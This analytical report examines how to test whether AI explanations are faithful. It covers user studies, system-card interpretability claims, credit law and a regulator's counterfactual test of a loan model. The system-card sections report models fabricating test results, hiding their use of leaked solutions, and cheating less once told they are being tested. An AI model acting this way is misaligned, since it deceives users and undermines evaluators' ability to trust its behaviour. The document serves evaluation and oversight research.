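Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources alone reduced agreement with wrong ones. Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. Explanations may also discourage people from checking answers. When Theta was right and gave no sources, an explanation cut the proportion of people likely to ask a follow-up question from 71 to 28 per cent.

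The experiment tests the usefulness of explanations but not their faithfulness. The researchers asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was, so each explanation was an argument for the answer rather than an account of how a model had reached it.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. People followed the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent of the time when its explanation didn't. Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may account for part of this gap.

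Cohen's team found the largest benefit, also on LSAT questions. The team chose questions so that ChatGPT-5 answered 60 per cent correctly. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5 per cent, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5 per cent, better than the AI alone. The group that saw explanations more often followed right answers and recovered from wrong ones.

The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles. In one study, 27 people's accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and was 49 per cent after they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. A likely reason is that readers can check a written argument against an LSAT question more easily than a description of shapes against a picture. But the LSAT groups had only 20 people each, and the much larger groups in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*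 gained nothing from expert explanations of LSAT answers. Those explanations were at most two sentences long, which may have left readers little to check.

### Experiments in medicine

In Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), 257 medical students in China each chose medicines for 15 patients with advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73 per cent of the time. The table shows by how many percentage points adding an explanation changed accuracy in this experiment and two of the earlier ones.

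| Experiment | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues, prescriptions | +6.3 | −4.9 | +3.3 |
| Kim and colleagues, facts without sources | +11.0 | −4.6 | +3.2 |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT questions | +26.7 | +20.0 | +24.0 |

Telling the students how uncertain the AI was didn't stop explanations from doing harm when it was wrong. In those cases, explanations lowered the students' performance by 6.6 points if the AI gave probabilities for two medicines, and by 3.1 points if it recommended one. Khanna and colleagues suggest giving explanations selectively, for example only when the AI's confidence is high. This might improve a lender's decisions, but it would leave applicants without explanations in the most doubtful cases.

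Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. GPT-4's diagnoses were also better when it wrote out its reasoning (80 per cent right, compared with 75), which may explain part of the gain. When the researchers kept only the cases where its diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. But that comparison left out the cases where the model's help mattered most, and in a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness, radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better.

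Spitzer and colleagues argue that the model's reasoning helped doctors spot its errors, but their figures give little support for this. Doctors accepted wrong diagnoses 30 per cent of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 25 to 31 per cent when they saw only the diagnosis. They did worse with a list of five possible diagnoses, accepting the first one in 63 to 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong.

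Whether explanations help also depends on the user's expertise. A study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 tested nearly 800 people, from the general public to primary care doctors, on diagnosing skin diseases. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts became more accurate mainly by deferring to the AI, and they trusted its explanations whether they were right or wrong. Clinicians did best with the prediction alone. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* adds that people relied on the AI more if they saw the explanation before forming their own view. Cohen's visual-puzzle study and the prescription experiment both asked for people's own answers first, so they may understate over-reliance on products that show the advice immediately.

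Researchers can also measure over-reliance by planting errors in a model's advice. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. Physicians who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial varied only the advice, but a lender could vary both the advice and the explanation by planting wrong recommendations and explaining only some of them.

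Most of these experiments used written cases. In the review and income experiments, people also learned after each case whether they had been right, which rarely happens in real work. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and so has far less chance to learn when the model is wrong.

### Why satisfaction ratings are a poor measure

Asking people whether an explanation is good is much easier than testing their decisions. For example, *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet et al., 2025) reports a survey and interviews about which explanations doctors considered most useful. Such answers can show what doctors want and whether they find an explanation clear, but not whether it improves diagnoses, because a doctor who has seen the explanation doesn't know what she would have decided without it.

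People's ratings of explanations often don't match how well they perform with them. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted a classifier's output better after seeing explanations they rated highly. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 53 per cent of people found expert explanations of beer reviews useful, compared with 38 per cent for the AI's, but the expert explanations did not lead to better decisions. The radiologists rated all formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed between formats. When Theta gave no sources, Kim's participants rated the justification for its answers almost the same whether the answer was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51).

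Ratings and performance sometimes agree. On the LSAT questions in Cohen's study, the AI's explanations got the highest ratings and also led to the best decisions. But a tester has to measure both to know whether they agree.

### Language models in place of people

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often have language models judge explanations instead. Marusich and colleagues describe Explingo, a system in which one model writes explanations and another grades them for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. These grades don't measure what a reader would decide. Model judges also vary in quality. GPT-4 did well in Chen and colleagues' simulatability tests, but Zaman and Srivastava's grader was often wrong about hints.

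Replacing the participants is harder, because the model has to make the same mistakes people do. A capable model would probably notice that 213 million isn't two-thirds of 430 million, but Kim's participants accepted most of the self-contradictory answers. A tester could tell a model to act like a hurried loan officer, but only an experiment with real loan officers can show whether the imitation is accurate. Clinicians and the public responded differently to the same explanations, so a model that imitates one group well may not imitate the other. Language models are therefore better suited to filtering out bad explanations before a human study than to replacing the study.

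### What applicants, officers and auditors need

Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, argues that explanations should suit the recipient's role and expertise and the stakes of the decision. A test should suit them too. For the loan model, reasonable outcome measures would be:

| Recipient | What the recipient needs to know | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Whether to contest the refusal, or what to change | Share of applicants whose next step succeeds |
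| Loan officer | When to overrule the model | Correct decisions, counted separately for right and wrong recommendations |
| Auditor | Whether the model uses something it shouldn't | Share of planted faults found, and false alarms on models without them |

The decision experiments above mostly test whether explanations meet a loan officer's needs. To test explanations for applicants, researchers could give volunteers invented profiles that the model has declined, and show half the volunteers the model's explanation. Each volunteer would change one realistic detail and resubmit the form, and the researchers would count the approvals in each group. If the model based its decisions on the postcode, volunteers who read "income too low" would probably win few approvals, however clear they found the explanation.

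A test for auditors could follow the auditing games, with a comparison group of auditors who don't see the explanations.

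## How developers can check interpretability claims before release

The loan model's vendor might want to announce at launch that it examined the model's internals and found no sign that postcodes affect decisions. Developers of general-purpose models already publish similar claims in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards are detailed enough that readers can trace some of these claims to the evidence.

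### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (September 2025) describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a leading model's internals. On about 52,000 prompts from a suite that tempts models into deceptive acts such as blackmail, Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively only twice. But it was also far more likely than earlier models to consider that it might be in a test. Anthropic examined its internals because this good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

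The researchers identified internal representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, and measured how inhibiting them changed the model's behaviour. They concluded that this recognition had become stronger during training and influenced some of the model's behaviour, even when the model didn't mention it. With the representations inhibited, Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic added that it didn't understand the mechanism, and that deception wasn't needed to explain the effect, because recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

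Anthropic had much less evidence about the model's written reasoning. It said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Its best earlier ones, including the hint tests by Chen and colleagues, relied on kinds of subtle misbehaviour that recent models seldom show, so their results were no longer very informative. Anthropic still expected the reasoning to be "reasonably faithful", because reviewers of data from late in training had found no reasoning that was clearly misleading about what the model did next. That review could catch a model that plans one thing and does another, but not the loan model, whose sentence about low income is consistent with a refusal even if the postcode was the real cause.

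### Later cards

A year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, did include a score for "unfaithful thinking". The score measures how much the model's thinking would surprise someone who had seen only its output, averaged over about 4,100 automated investigations. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than two other recent models. But the score compares two texts that the same model wrote, so if the loan model gives income as the reason in both its thinking and its answer, it will score well whatever caused the decision.

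Another test in the same card is closer to planting a hint, because the testers know where the answer came from. Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions had leaked into the files, for example in a newer version of the same package, and checked whether a model that used the leaked solution told the user. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1 per cent of the time. This result covers only the final message, so the model might still have mentioned the source in its thinking.

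Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in words, and asked it to find places where Mythos 5.1's internal states differed from what it wrote. In one coding session, Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no tools for running code. The autoencoder's descriptions of its activations at that point included "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic concluded that the model was aware of presenting false results. People reviewed the investigator's findings, and Anthropic judged that neither this nor the other patterns the investigator found indicated significant misalignment.

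Claims based on internal evidence vary in strength. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish" tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. It also wrote that interpretability analyses indicate Claude Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it performs them. The second claim is much harder to test because it requires that a difference in activations amounts to knowing something, while the first requires only that activations differ between tests and real use. Barez and colleagues warn in their November 2026 survey that researchers should consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

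### From an activation to "it knew it was being tested"

The claim that a model privately recognised a test depends on a chain of steps, any of which can fail. One case in the Mythos 5.1 card is a simulated conversation in which a user becomes heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and recommending friends and a therapist. Nobody in the conversation mentioned grading, but the autoencoder's descriptions included "reward-model scoring example" and "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated".

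Researchers first record a model's activations on a set of texts. Anthropic recorded them from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, mostly on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The findings therefore can't show how often the states they describe occur in ordinary use, and the released model may differ from the snapshot.

**Label.** Next, a tool or a person puts the activation into words. Natural language autoencoders' descriptions often contain made-up details, but grading came up at several points in this text, which makes that theme more credible. Šekrst and Geld raise a bigger problem, which is that the activation might reflect only that the conversation looks artificial. Anthropic could test this by running the autoencoder on real conversations of similar length and subject. If the descriptions mention grading just as often there, they are not evidence that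 the model recognised a test.

Someone then has to decide whether the labels show that the model recognised a test, and whether that recognition affected its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had a judge model score each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic's definition requires that the model "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice", which is a causal claim, but a judge that reads descriptions can only infer causation. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect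 on the model's behaviour.

Developers can better test whether a representation causes a behaviour by changing the model's internal state and running it again. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that inhibiting representations related to tests and monitoring made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The model may have cooperated more because it no longer recognised the tests, or because the inhibition damaged something else, such as its ability to recognise a harmful request. Researchers can check for damage by inhibiting random directions with the same strength, and they should also confirm that awareness fell. The summary describes a plot of six steering conditions in which awareness and misaligned behaviour generally rose together, which is the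 opposite of what one would expect if lower awareness caused the misbehaviour.

Showing that a feature predicts a behavior is weaker evidence that it causes the behavior than changing the feature and observing the effect. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, features linked to test awareness explained a small part of the variation in whether the model mentioned being tested and in whether it misbehaved. Activations on the prompt alone also weakly predicted whether the model mentioned being tested, which Anthropic took as some evidence of causation. But a model's activations on a given prompt are the same every time, so this analysis can only compare different prompts. Whatever makes one prompt look more artificial than another could cause both the activation and the remark about testing.

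Even if every earlier step holds, the finding is about behaviour in tests. Anthropic acknowledges that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests probably isn't enough to give confidence about real use. The summary of the Mythos Preview findings puts the rate of internal awareness at about 29 per cent of audit scenarios and treats behaviour in the other 71 per cent as a more reliable signal. That is reasonable only if the tools detect most cases of awareness, because any they miss are included in the 71 per cent.

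Developers can also run a simple check without access to a model's internals by telling the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice placed models in an environment that tempts them to cheat on a task, then added one line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so the experiment gives the kind of estimate that the system card lacks. The estimate is tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and used only one environment and one line, which was chosen because it had looked the most telling in earlier work. Being told about a test may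 also affect a model differently from suspecting one.

### Falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could be used to evaluate models, not just study them, if its claims met three scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the analysis or slightly change the conditions. It is predictive if it specifies how the model will behave on untested cases.

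Each standard supports a different use. A developer who wants to repair a known fault needs a falsifiable claim about its cause, because otherwise the developer can't tell whether the repair addressed that cause. Reproducibility matters more when the outputs look fine and the developer is searching for a faulty mechanism behind them, since a finding that disappears on a second run may be noise. Predictive claims let a developer write tests for failures that haven't happened yet.

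The verdict covers four families of method:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have chosen, then bases its answer on them. In one study of knee X-rays, results improved when experts corrected the model's predicted concepts. But the concepts seldom transfer to other tasks. Sparse autoencoders don't produce reproducible features, partly because the features depend on the training data. For example, researchers found a feature for refusing requests when they used chat-formatted text, but not when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

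No family of methods in the table passes all three standards. That seems right as a warning, but the table grades methods, and only claims can be true or false. Lee and colleagues give attention a failing grade on falsifiability because researchers often use heat-maps as illustrations, without stating what would count against them. But a deletion test can refute the claim that the highlighted words caused the answer, and attention's near-random score on FEVER came close to refuting it. Similarly, two sparse autoencoders may learn different features while a particular claim about one feature holds up in every test.

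A more serious objection is that an explanation can be robust without being faithful. Lee and colleagues expect explanations that stay the same under varied conditions to be generally faithful, but the Guided Backpropagation maps in Adebayo and colleagues' scrambling test were stable because they depended so little on what the model had learned. Lee and colleagues do call falsifiability and reproducibility necessary but not sufficient, so they also rely on prediction. Prediction helps a great deal, but rival explanations can make the same predictions on every case tried so far.

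The table also has no rows for natural language autoencoders, a model's own reasoning, or circuits, which several of the claims above rely on. A developer therefore can't tell whether a claim is sound by looking up its method in the table, and has to test the claim itself.

### A checklist for one claim

Before release, a developer can follow a procedure based on the three standards. Suppose the loan vendor claims that a direction in the model's activations carries the postcode's influence on decisions.

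1. State the claim so that it could be false. This one is false if exchanging the direction's values between two forms with different postcodes leaves the decisions as they were.
2. Name the behaviour and the range of inputs, such as approvals and refusals on English-language forms from the past three years.
3. Fix the test in advance, including the pass mark. The vendor might require the exchange to reverse at least 80 per cent of the decisions that changing the postcode on the form reverses.
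4. Compare the result with a simple baseline and a random control. The baseline could be the difference in means between forms with favoured and disfavoured postcodes, and the control a random direction of the same strength.
5. Test on held-out cases, with postcodes that played no part in finding the direction.
6. Report failures, including the pairs on which the exchange didn't work and any other directions that the vendor tried and dropped.

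The first three steps make the claim falsifiable and stop the vendor from adjusting the test to suit the result. The random control and the held-out cases test whether the finding was a fluke, and the held-out cases also test prediction. Step 6 lets readers see how selective the vendor has been. A pass is much weaker evidence if the vendor tried 40 directions and reported only the one that passed.

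Anthropic's claim about the invented game results, "The model is aware that it made this up", is hard to refute as it stands and would need revision to pass. A testable version would be that the autoencoder's descriptions mention fabrication more often when the model reports a test it never ran than when it reports a real one. The claim could cover coding sessions with the released model instead of an early snapshot. Anthropic could then decide which phrases count as mentioning fabrication and how large a difference it requires before collecting 100 sessions of each kind.

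The obvious baseline is a model that reads only the transcript. The original session had no tools for running code, so a careful reader could work out that the results were invented. Suppose the autoencoder's descriptions flag 80 of the 100 invented reports and 10 of the real ones, while the text-only model flags 95 invented reports and 2 real ones. The activations would then contain information about fabrication, but an auditor looking for invented results would do better using the text-only model instead.

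Neither figure would show whether the model uses that information, as the word "aware" suggests it does. To test this, researchers could steer the model as in the rhyming experiment, changing "never ran it" to "ran it" in the description, and then ask the model whether it had run the test. If its answer changes, and an equally large random change doesn't have the same effect, the internal state partly affects what the model reports about itself.

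Anthropic could use other kinds of fabrication as held-out cases, such as a model's claim to have read a file it never opened. In the card, Anthropic says that people reviewed its findings, but it doesn't mention comparing them with honest sessions or intervening on this example. The most informative failures to publish would be honest reports that were wrongly described as fabricated. If there were many, the autoencoder might tend to write about fabrication whenever a model reports a test result.

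## What the law requires, and how a regulator could test an explanation

The loan vendor can choose whether to follow such a checklist, but it has less choice about following the law. In the EU and the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must usually give that person some explanation of the decision, and banking supervisors can ask how well the lender understands its model. Some of these duties require an explanation to be true, while others require only that it be intelligible, or that the lender give one at all.

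### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, a category with extra obligations. Three of its articles concern explanations.

Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it (here, the lender), to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer's instructions must also include information relevant to explaining the output, but only "where applicable", and a developer could argue that no such information applies to its model. In any case, the duty concerns whether deployers can understand the output. A loan officer who knows that "0.90" is the model's probability for "decline" can interpret that output without knowing what caused it.

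Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. This can conflict with Article 13. In the experiment with the fictional model Theta, explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. A vendor that adds explanations to make its output easier to interpret, in line with Article 13, may therefore make overseers less critical of that output.

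Under Article 86, an applicant can obtain from the lender, as the system's deployer, "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and has, she believes, harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't mention accuracy. A court might well hold that a false account of the main elements isn't an explanation of the decision at all, but the Act has no test for telling true accounts from false ones, and an explanation such as "income too low" can be clear even when it is false. The lender may also know no more than the applicant about why the model produced its output.

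The high-risk obligations for credit systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among these systems. For AI in products with their own safety rules, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. According to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026), these fixed delays replaced a European Commission proposal to make the timing depend on readiness. The obligations should therefore begin on those dates even if the European standard on transparency is still a draft.

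Many vendors build on a general-purpose model from another company. The EU has a voluntary code of practice for the developers of such models. Its first chapter, on transparency, includes a form setting out the information that developers need to share (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, *Managing explanations*, Bank for International Settlements, 2025). The loan vendor could learn something about the underlying model from a completed form, but not why the model declined a particular applicant.

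### What the EU's Court of Justice counts as an explanation

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The leading case on how this right applies to credit is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide the required information. In the dispute that followed, another court asked the CJEU how far the right extends.

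The explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge the automated decision", according to the CJEU's press release. The company has to describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. It doesn't have to disclose the algorithm, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes. A complicated formula wouldn't satisfy the duty, because most people couldn't use it. The Court suggested it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

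The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful as well as intelligible. The purpose of the right supports this reading, because people cannot effectively challenge a decision if they are given a false reason for it. If the lender declined the applicant because of her postcode but told her that her income was too low, she would send in her payslips, which would not address the real reason.

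The ruling is harder to apply to a language model than to a conventional credit score, because the score's designers can state the principles they chose, but nobody wrote down the model's. The Court's suggestion of explaining how different data would have changed the result is more practical, because the lender can change the form and run the model again. The lender shouldn't rely only on asking the model, because when researchers asked language models for the smallest change that would have altered their answers, the models were usually wrong.

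The right covers decisions that are solely automated, but the Court interprets this broadly. In its earlier SCHUFA ruling, it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. A lender probably can't escape the duty by having an officer approve whatever the model recommends. If officers decide independently, the applicant may still be able to use Article 86, which doesn't require the decision to be solely automated.

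### American credit law

The most explicit duty of faithfulness is in American law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons and indicate the principal ones. *Circular 2023-03* (2023), from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), says the reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered". If the model used only the postcode, giving "income too low" as the reason breaches this rule, however clear and plausible it is. If the model used both income and postcode but gave the postcode more weight, leaving out the postcode probably breaches the rule too, because it was a principal reason.

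Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants regulators to enforce these requirements and reject the claim that a model's complexity excuses a lender from meeting them. That excuse seems weak, because a lender that can't describe its model's computation can still test whether changing an applicant's postcode changes the decision.

### What banking supervisors ask

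Supervisors are mainly concerned with whether a bank controls the risks of using its models. In April 2026, three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on managing those risks. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the agency that supervises national banks, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticize banks for not following it. The OCC also withdrew a 2021 handbook that, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, had called for banks to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. Better Markets wants the agencies to reverse the exclusion, arguing that it leaves banks to govern their least understood systems without a rulebook.

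In November 2026, the OCC issued a framework (OCC (2026)) to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when classifying a system's risk. The framework creates no new requirements for banks and leaves their existing legal obligations in place, so a national bank that uses a language model must still give accurate reasons for refusing credit.

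NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports Better Markets' complaint that the guidance does not address models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The audits would probably achieve more, since American lenders must already give rejected applicants reasons, and it is harder to check whether those reasons are true. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, describes a new set of questions, documents and risk tiers that their examiners may use.

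Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, has gone further with *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI models, including those from outside vendors. Under the guideline, institutions should set explainability requirements, which may depend on a model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. People independent of the developers then review the model, and may confirm that its outputs are "appropriately explainable". OSFI expanded this part of the guideline after institutions asked for more guidance. But the guideline doesn't name a test of whether an explanation is true, so a reviewer could approve the loan model because it gives a readable reason for every refusal.

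Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge this problem more openly. They warn that explanations, including a language model's written reasoning, can be plausible but misleading, and that there is no universally accepted way to measure their correctness. They define explainability as answering "why" and interpretability as answering "how", the reverse of NIST's usage. They also point out that existing rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

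They propose allowing some exceptions. A bank could use a model that falls slightly short of the explainability standard if it performs much better than simpler models and the bank adds safeguards. These might include human oversight, automatic shutdown in extreme conditions, and frequent tests, some by third parties, of whether the model's outputs stay consistent. Such safeguards would help against an erratic model but would do less for the declined applicant, because a model that penalises her postcode every time is still consistent.

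| Duty | Who owes it to whom | What it mainly demands |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Developer to lender | Intelligibility |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Developer and lender, for the people overseeing the system | Intelligibility |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Lender to applicant | Intelligibility, and arguably faithfulness |
| Code of practice, transparency chapter | Developer of a general-purpose model to those who build on it and to regulators | Disclosure |
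| GDPR, after C-203/22 | Company responsible for an automated decision to the person affected | Faithfulness and intelligibility |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Lender to applicant | Faithfulness |
| OSFI's Guideline E-23 | Financial institution to supervisor | Intelligibility, to a level that the institution sets |
| US guidance and OCC framework of 2026 | Nobody, since neither is enforceable | No particular standard of explanation |

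### A test for the loan model

A regulator that wanted to enforce the duties of faithfulness could test the lender's explanations by changing the forms. Suppose it is checking refusals for which the stated reason is low income:

1. Draw cases at random from the lender's log of real refusals, and keep the model's version and settings fixed.
2. Make four altered copies of each form. In one, raise the income to a level at which the lender usually approves. In another, change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the postcode. Change both in the third. In the fourth, change something that shouldn't matter, such as the reference number.
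3. Run the original and each copy 20 times, to allow for random variation.
4. Compare the numbers of refusals, using limits chosen in advance.

The table shows invented results for three applicants, all of whom the lender told that their income was too low.

| Form | Refusals for Ana | Refusals for Beth | Refusals for Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Higher income | 2 | 18 | 20 |
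| Different postcode | 18 | 3 | 19 |
| Both changes | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Different reference number | 19 | 19 | 20 |

Ana's explanation passes because her income, not her postcode, affected the decision. Beth's explanation names a factor that had almost no effect and leaves out the one that affected the decision. Carol's explanation is true but incomplete, because either a low income or the wrong postcode is enough for her to be refused. A regulator that changed only one factor at a time would miss this, since neither change has much effect alone.

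The regulator can therefore count two kinds of failure. An explanation has an omission if it doesn't mention the postcode and changing the postcode prevents at least 10 of the 20 refusals, either on the original form or on the form with the higher income. It has an idle reason if changing the income prevents fewer than 10 refusals, whichever postcode is on the form. Beth's explanation has both failures, and Carol's has only an omission.

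A limit of 10 makes false alarms rare. Suppose a change has no effect and the model refuses half the time, which is when random variation is greatest. The altered form would then have at least 10 fewer refusals than the original in only about one comparison in 900. The regulator could rerun any failing case to check. But if changing the reference number often makes a large difference, the model is too unstable for the other comparisons to be very informative.

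Choosing which unstated factors to change is harder. A regulator could start with characteristics that the law protects and details that often stand in for them, such as postcodes and first names. It could also search the lender's log for fields that predict refusals among applicants with similar incomes. The altered forms need to be believable, so a new postcode needs a matching street and town. An explanation that passes has been tested only for the factors that the regulator tried.

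### How many cases are enough

Suppose that the regulator tests 300 refusals and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, then

chance of no failures in n cases = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 1 per cent, the chance of finding no failures in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A regulator who finds none can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, after n cases without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 5 per cent requires about 60 cases without a failure, and a limit of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000. If 3 of the 300 cases fail, the upper limit rises to about 2.6 per cent.

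The cases have to be separate applications, because running one application 300 times gives precise information about one applicant and almost none about the others. Applications from a single branch or a single week may also be too similar to count as independent.

The limit applies only to failures the test can detect. If the test catches half of the false explanations, 300 cases with no detected failure imply a true rate below about 2 per cent.

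A low overall failure rate can also hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose 2 per cent of refused applicants live in the disfavoured postcodes, and the lender gives a quarter of them a false reason. The overall failure rate is then only 0.5 per cent, and a random sample of 300 has about a 22 per cent chance of containing no failures. A regulator worried about those postcodes should draw a separate sample of 300 refusals from them. About a quarter of those explanations would probably fail, which is too many to attribute to chance.

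### What each level of access permits

The test above needs only the model's decisions and its stated reasons. With more access, an inspector could use other kinds of test.

| Access | What an inspector can do | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Change forms and compare decisions with the stated reasons | Lenders, regulators, and researchers or consumer groups with a test account |
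| Reasoning text | Plant a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it; edit the reasoning, if the system allows it, and see whether the decision changes | Vendors, lenders whose contracts provide for it, and auditors bound by confidentiality |
| Activations | Look for a representation of the postcode; copy activations between forms and see whether the decision changes | Model developers, and auditors working on the developer's own computers |
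| Weights | Train copies with planted faults to find out whether an explanation tool detects them; repeat any other test without the developer's help | Model developers, and perhaps a government laboratory with strict security |

A consumer group couldn't simply send the lender hundreds of invented applications, because false statements on a loan form may be a crime. It would need a test account, which a regulator could require the lender to provide.

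Lenders that rent a model through an online service often can't see its activations or weights, and may not see its full reasoning. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a British survey in which half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. A regulator might therefore have to deal with the vendor or the developer of the underlying model instead of the lender.

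Tools that read activations helped little in the CHIVE study, so a regulator with a limited budget would probably learn more from another 300 cases than from a map of the model's features. Internal access is more valuable when outputs may be misleading, for example when a model might behave differently because it detects an inspection.

### Explanations built to satisfy the inspector

A lender or vendor that knows how a regulator tests explanations can design its explanations to pass. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research showing that people can manipulate opaque models to produce misleading explanations. They also cite an argument that methods for explaining a model after training don't work when the parties have opposing interests, partly because these methods don't yield a single true reason. If several explanations fit a decision, the lender can choose the one that suits it best.

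A vendor can fit its explanations to a test without meaning to. Suppose it tests them every month and keeps only the versions that pass. Some of these will be more truthful, but others will just be better at passing the test. If every inspection tests the model by changing the postcode, the vendor may train the model until postcodes no longer affect its output, without noticing that the model has begun to rely on school names instead.

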